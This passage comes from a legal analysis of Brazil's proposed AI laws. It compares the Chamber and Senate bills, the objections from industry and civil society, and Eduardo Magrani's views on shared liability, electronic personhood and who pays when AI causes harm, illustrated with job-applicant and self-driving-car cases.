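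Magrani also suggested that responsibilities might differ between sectors. The AI Act places broadly the same duties on high-risk systems in every field, whereas the Senate bill allows sector regulators to relax or waive duties. The Senate bill is therefore closer to his 2022 request than the AI Act is, even though he admired the European law. But it provides less of the legal certainty he wanted, since a company that sells the same system to hospitals and banks might have to follow two sets of rules.

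### Industry's objection

Business groups argue that the bill would raise costs and slow innovation. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta shortly before the committee vote in December 2024. IAB called the July 2024 version extremely complex and recommended regulating uses of AI through general principles, because rules tied to technical standards soon become obsolete. In *Regulação da IA*, Becker and Prado (2025) accepted that the debate was necessary but urged Congress not to repeat past regulatory mistakes. Both are lawyers in private practice, and Prado also advises a Brazilian AI industry association. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to provide predictability might create uncertainty instead.

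The Senate had already made concessions. Gomes made the preliminary assessment optional and removed impact assessment requirements he considered excessive. The bill also provides for simpler rules for some research and public-interest projects, separate criteria for small firms, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under supervision for a limited time.

The lack of a law also causes problems. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, wrote in its guide to the bill that having no specific framework creates legal uncertainty. When the Chamber postponed its vote until after the October 2026 elections, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result as a regulatory vacuum for companies, which still had to meet strict demands from the electoral court.

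The concessions mainly help companies with low-risk products. A small firm selling diagnostic software would still need tests, records and an impact assessment unless its regulator relaxed those requirements. Magrani's criteria give industry only limited support, because he wanted certainty for companies but expected a more detailed law to provide it.

### Civil society's objection

Civil society critics argue that the Senate weakened the bill. The most disputed change came in December 2024, when Gomes took the AI systems of internet platforms off the high-risk list. He said the entry was too generic and that the law must never be used to restrict freedom of expression. In the same report, he kept risks to the democratic process and the integrity of information among the criteria for adding new uses to the list, so regulators might have been able to return some of those systems to it.

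He also rejected amendments that would have guaranteed human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties, leaving worker protection mostly to later policy. Workers would still have some of this protection, because AI used to dismiss them is already high-risk and so carries the general right to human review, with its limits.

Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, proposed new wording for Article 12, which covers the preliminary assessment. It feared that large corporate groups could avoid their duties by leaving high-risk development to companies they would later absorb. An optional assessment makes this easier, because regulators may not learn about a risky system until it is already in use.

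Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* was more favourable. It compared the November and December 2024 versions and concluded that the bill still protected fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil's founder, Bruno Bioni, had helped write the original draft, so the organisation had some stake in the bill's success, but also good reason to notice if senators had severely weakened it. The duties for high-risk systems survived, and the list of bans grew. The critics have a stronger case on platforms and the preliminary assessment, where the Senate clearly made concessions.

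## Who pays for harm caused by AI: Magrani's work and the two bills

Magrani has written about liability for AI in general, but not about the liability clauses of either bill. In his interview with APDPO, he listed the responsibility of AI developers among the points legislators should watch. He said harm can come from several inputs and actions, which makes it hard to assign responsibility among those involved. He advised legislators to approach the question with caution but did not propose a rule. In 2022, he had suggested that mapping AI by sector would help attribute different responsibilities.

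Suppose software rejects a qualified job applicant because of a flaw. One company designed the model, another supplied the training data, and the employer chose the cut-off score. Each can blame the others, and the applicant can't see any of their files.

### Shared liability in Magrani's 2019 article

Magrani (2019), in *New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence*, called this problem "distributed irresponsibility". Nobody pays because the victim cannot show that any one party's conduct caused the harm. Machine learning makes this more likely, since even the programmers may be unable to explain a result.

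The article draws on a Portuguese-language chapter that Magrani wrote with Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola for a book edited by Caitlin Mulholland and Ana Frazão. Both texts date from 2019, before either bill existed. Frazão later served on the Senate's commission of jurists on AI, and Mulholland spoke at its hearing on liability.

Magrani proposed sharing liability among the parties according to what each could control or influence. He compared this to an air crash, which may be caused by the aircraft or by any of the people and institutions in the aviation system. He also discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist messages within a day. Microsoft blamed users who had exploited a weakness. Magrani drew on researchers who thought the company was still responsible for considering such misuse and should have monitored Tay closely in its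 first 24 hours.

Control is a sensible basis for dividing the cost among defendants, but it does not help a victim who cannot tell who controlled what. If each party owes only its own share, the job applicant needs the evidence that is missing. Joint liability would avoid this, because the applicant could claim the full amount from one party, which could then recover the other parties' shares from them. Magrani did not say whether shared liability should work this way.

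Magrani compared strict and fault-based liability by the incentives they create. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing 1 million reais of harm, an expected cost of 10,000 reais. Under strict liability, a company would save money on average by paying 6,000 reais to remove the flaw, but not by paying 15,000. Under fault-based liability, a company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss. Magrani noted that this gives potential victims more reason to be careful. That is a weak argument for fault-based liability for AI, since a job applicant, for example, can do little to guard against a faulty model.

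Magrani thought the manufacturer should be responsible for the time being, following the logic of consumer law. In Brazil, that mostly means strict liability. But he also worried about discouraging innovation and argued that some flaws are useful because they help developers improve a product faster.

Strict liability does not fully solve distributed irresponsibility, because the victim must still prove causation. Magrani considered a proposal to presume the causal link when the companies involved belong to the same economic group. He thought this would help in several kinds of cases but could be unfair when the harm came from the combined actions of people, institutions and machines.

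### Legal personality for autonomous systems

Magrani thought liability should also depend on how autonomous a system is. He used a scale by the researcher Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, based on four stages of decision-making: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The more stages a system handles alone, the less its manufacturer can predict its behavior. Ordinary product liability suits a robot vacuum cleaner but might not suit a robot doctor that replaced human physicians.

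For such systems, Magrani was open to insurance, compensation funds and perhaps legal personality, which would let a machine hold rights and duties, as a company does. The European Parliament had proposed a status of "electronic person" for smart robots in February 2017, along with compulsory insurance and a fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposed status.

Magrani wrote that the reasons for electronic personhood "are not there yet", but that lawmakers should not rule it out in the future. In a footnote, he suggested that AI could receive a limited legal status in the medium term to help ensure that victims are compensated. He also acknowledged the concern that companies might use this status to escape responsibility.

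That concern is a strong reason to reject personhood. A robot has no money, so a victim who sued it would still depend on insurance or a fund, and neither requires the robot to be a legal person.

Linking liability to autonomy can also give companies an incentive to leave out safeguards, because doing so could reduce their liability. Magrani wrote that human responsibility decreases as a robot doctor's decisions become more independent, and that a manufacturer who programmed the robot to consult a human when unsure would take on more responsibility.

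The European Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI in its October 2020 resolution on liability, according to *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, 2022). Magrani is not known to have revised his view, and he did not mention personhood to APDPO. AI systems have become much more autonomous since 2019, so the conditions under which he would reconsider the question are closer to being met than when he wrote.

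### The Chamber bill's fault rule

Article 6 of the Chamber bill set guidelines for future liability rules. Under the official text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Estabelece fundamentos, princípios e diretrizes para o desenvolvimento e a aplicação* (2023), those rules had to base liability on fault unless another law provided otherwise. They also had to consider each party's actual participation, the specific harms to be prevented or remedied, and whether the party could show reasonable efforts to comply, in line with international standards and best market practice.

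There were two exceptions:

- **Consumers.** Liability was strict where the use of AI involved a consumer relationship, but only up to each party's actual participation in the harm.
- **Public services.** Public bodies and private providers of public services had to pay for harm caused by their agents, and could recover the money from an agent who had acted negligently or intentionally.

The limit in the consumer exception could have weakened existing protection. The Consumer Defence Code generally lets a consumer claim the full amount from any of the suppliers responsible. The same sentence of the bill set the limit and required compliance with the Code, so courts would have had to decide which prevailed.

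Article 8 also allowed sector bodies to set "rights, duties and responsibilities". This was close to Magrani's idea that responsibilities might differ by sector, but the bill gave those bodies little guidance beyond its preference for fault-based liability.

Deputy Bismarck's original text did not specify whether liability would be fault-based or strict, but it distinguished between a system's developers and its operators. Nascimento, Souza and Oliveira (2021), in *A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos para caracterização da responsabilidade*, interpreted this to mean that developers would be liable for harm caused by how a system was built, and operators for harm caused by what it learned in use. They warned that tracing the origin of a problem in a neural network may be very hard, much the same difficulty Magrani had described.

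The version that passed dropped the distinction and added the preference for fault-based liability. Deputies rejected an amendment by Bohn Gass that would have made the type of liability depend on the kind of AI, its risk, its autonomy and the parties involved. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto preferred the amendment's wording. They argued that the fault rule favoured AI companies and left victims to prove carelessness without access to the information they needed.

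### The hearing of 13 May 2022

Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, made the case against the fault rule to the jurists' commission. He gave four reasons, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022):

- A general preference for fault was pointless, because a later law would have to set the actual rules and could ignore it.
- If Brazilian law had any preference for activities with above-average risk, it was for strict liability, under both the Civil Code and consumer law.
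- AI is a tool with many uses, so a single liability rule for all of them made as little sense as a single rule for all medical techniques.
- Existing law already covered harm caused by AI.

Schreiber concluded that the bill should leave liability out altogether. He said detailed rules would be useful but would dominate a bill meant to set general guidelines.

The other three speakers also opposed the fault rule. Mulholland said that carelessness would be too hard for victims to prove because AI is opaque. Nelson Rosenvald argued that only strict liability would let a victim claim from any of several parties and leave those parties to argue about fault among themselves afterwards. Gisela Sampaio thought a single regime was impossible, but would choose strict liability for manufacturers and developers if she had to pick one. She suggested that a separate law on self-driving cars might make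 sense, an idea similar to Magrani's sectoral approach.

The fault rule has a reasonable case behind it, though nobody on the panel defended it. Many uses of AI are nearly harmless, such as recommending a film, and strict liability for all of them would be excessive. A fault rule also rewards companies that follow good standards. The bill kept strict liability in consumer cases and for public services, so the fault rule would have applied largely between businesses, which can allocate risk by contract and buy insurance.

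This defence works for a factory that buys faulty forecasting software, but not for the job applicant, who has no contract with the developer and may not count as a consumer. The applicant would have to prove carelessness unless a court applied the Civil Code's rule on inherently risky activities. The case for sparing harmless systems is sound, but it supports grading liability by risk more than making fault the default.

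### The Senate bill in 2023 and 2024

The jurists did not follow Schreiber's advice to leave liability out of the bill. The Senado Federal print of the bill, as introduced in May 2023, had a separate chapter on liability. Article 27 required suppliers and operators to repair harm in full, however autonomous the system was. Liability was strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For other systems, suppliers and operators were presumed to be at fault unless they proved otherwise.

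Under Article 28, a defendant could avoid liability by proving either that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the harm was due solely to the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event. Careful testing was no defence for a high-risk system. Article 29 kept the Consumer Defence Code in force alongside these rules.

The Senate bill's scheme resembled the European Parliament's 2020 proposal, which combined strict liability for operators of high-risk systems with presumed fault for other operators. The Parliament also proposed joint liability and caps on compensation, including €2 million for death or injury. The Senate bill had no caps, but it limited each party's strict liability to the extent of its participation in the harm. This limit fits Magrani's idea of shared liability and has the same weakness, because the victim may have to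 work out each party's share.

The December 2024 text moved closer to Schreiber's position. It no longer ties strict liability to the high-risk tier. Consumer cases stay under the Consumer Defence Code, and other cases stay under the Civil Code and special laws. Courts must consider the system's autonomy, its risk and the parties involved when they choose the type of liability. These criteria are close to those in the amendment the Chamber rejected in 2021.

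Judges must also shift the burden of proof when the victim is at a disadvantage or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. This could cover causation as well as fault, so it may address distributed irresponsibility better than the 2023 version did. The same text divides duties more clearly between developers and deployers, which Gomes listed among his main improvements. A victim could use a breach of those duties as evidence of fault.

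The 2024 text is less predictable, however. The 2023 version put hiring software on the high-risk list, so the job applicant could rely on strict liability. Under the 2024 version, a judge would first have to decide whether using such software is an inherently risky activity.

### A self-driving car injures a pedestrian

Suppose a fully self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a crossing while its owner sits in the passenger seat. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and nobody can explain why. The carmaker bought the software from another company and sold the car under its own brand.

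The Consumer Defence Code treats bystanders injured by a defective product as consumers, so the pedestrian could probably use consumer law under all three texts. The main differences in a claim against the carmaker would be:

| Text | What the pedestrian must prove | What the carmaker can prove to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber bill, 2021 | Injury and causation under consumer law; also fault if the court does not accept the pedestrian as a consumer | Under consumer law, that the car had no defect or that the pedestrian or a third party was solely to blame |
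| Senate bill, May 2023 | Injury and causation | That it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the pedestrian, a third party or an outside event was the sole cause |
| Senate text, December 2024 | Injury and causation, unless the judge shifts the burden | Under consumer law, that the car had no defect or that the pedestrian or a third party was solely to blame |

The 2023 version is the strictest because the carmaker cannot avoid liability by proving that the car had no defect. This makes little difference here, since a car that fails to detect someone on a crossing is almost certainly less safe than people can reasonably expect. The 2023 definition of a supplier also covers a company that commissions a system and sells it under its own brand, so the carmaker could not simply refer the pedestrian to the software company.

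The owner's position is less clear. The 2023 version excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of an operator, and the 2024 version exempts private non-commercial use. Under both, ordinary law would therefore apply to the owner, while the bill would cover a robotaxi company. Sampaio told the commission that Brazilian courts would probably hold the owner of a fully self-driving car strictly liable, because they already hold owners liable when someone who borrows their car drives carelessly. She added that the outcome would depend on facts such as the car's level of autonomy and whether the owner had skipped a software update.

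Under Magrani's 2019 approach, the carmaker would probably also pay. Self-driving cars would most likely remain under consumer law, because Chagal-Feferkorn's scale places them below robot doctors. Magrani would then look at what the software company and the owner could control. An owner who had ignored a safety update might bear part of the cost, while one who had only sat in the passenger seat would have had little control over the accident.

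Article 27 of the 2023 bill made autonomy irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas Magrani thought greater autonomy might eventually require different rules. The 2024 text is closer to his view because courts must take autonomy into account. The liability rules in the three texts include neither the compulsory insurance nor the compensation fund that he considered for more autonomous machines. Either could pay the pedestrian promptly while the carmaker and the software company argued over how much each owed.
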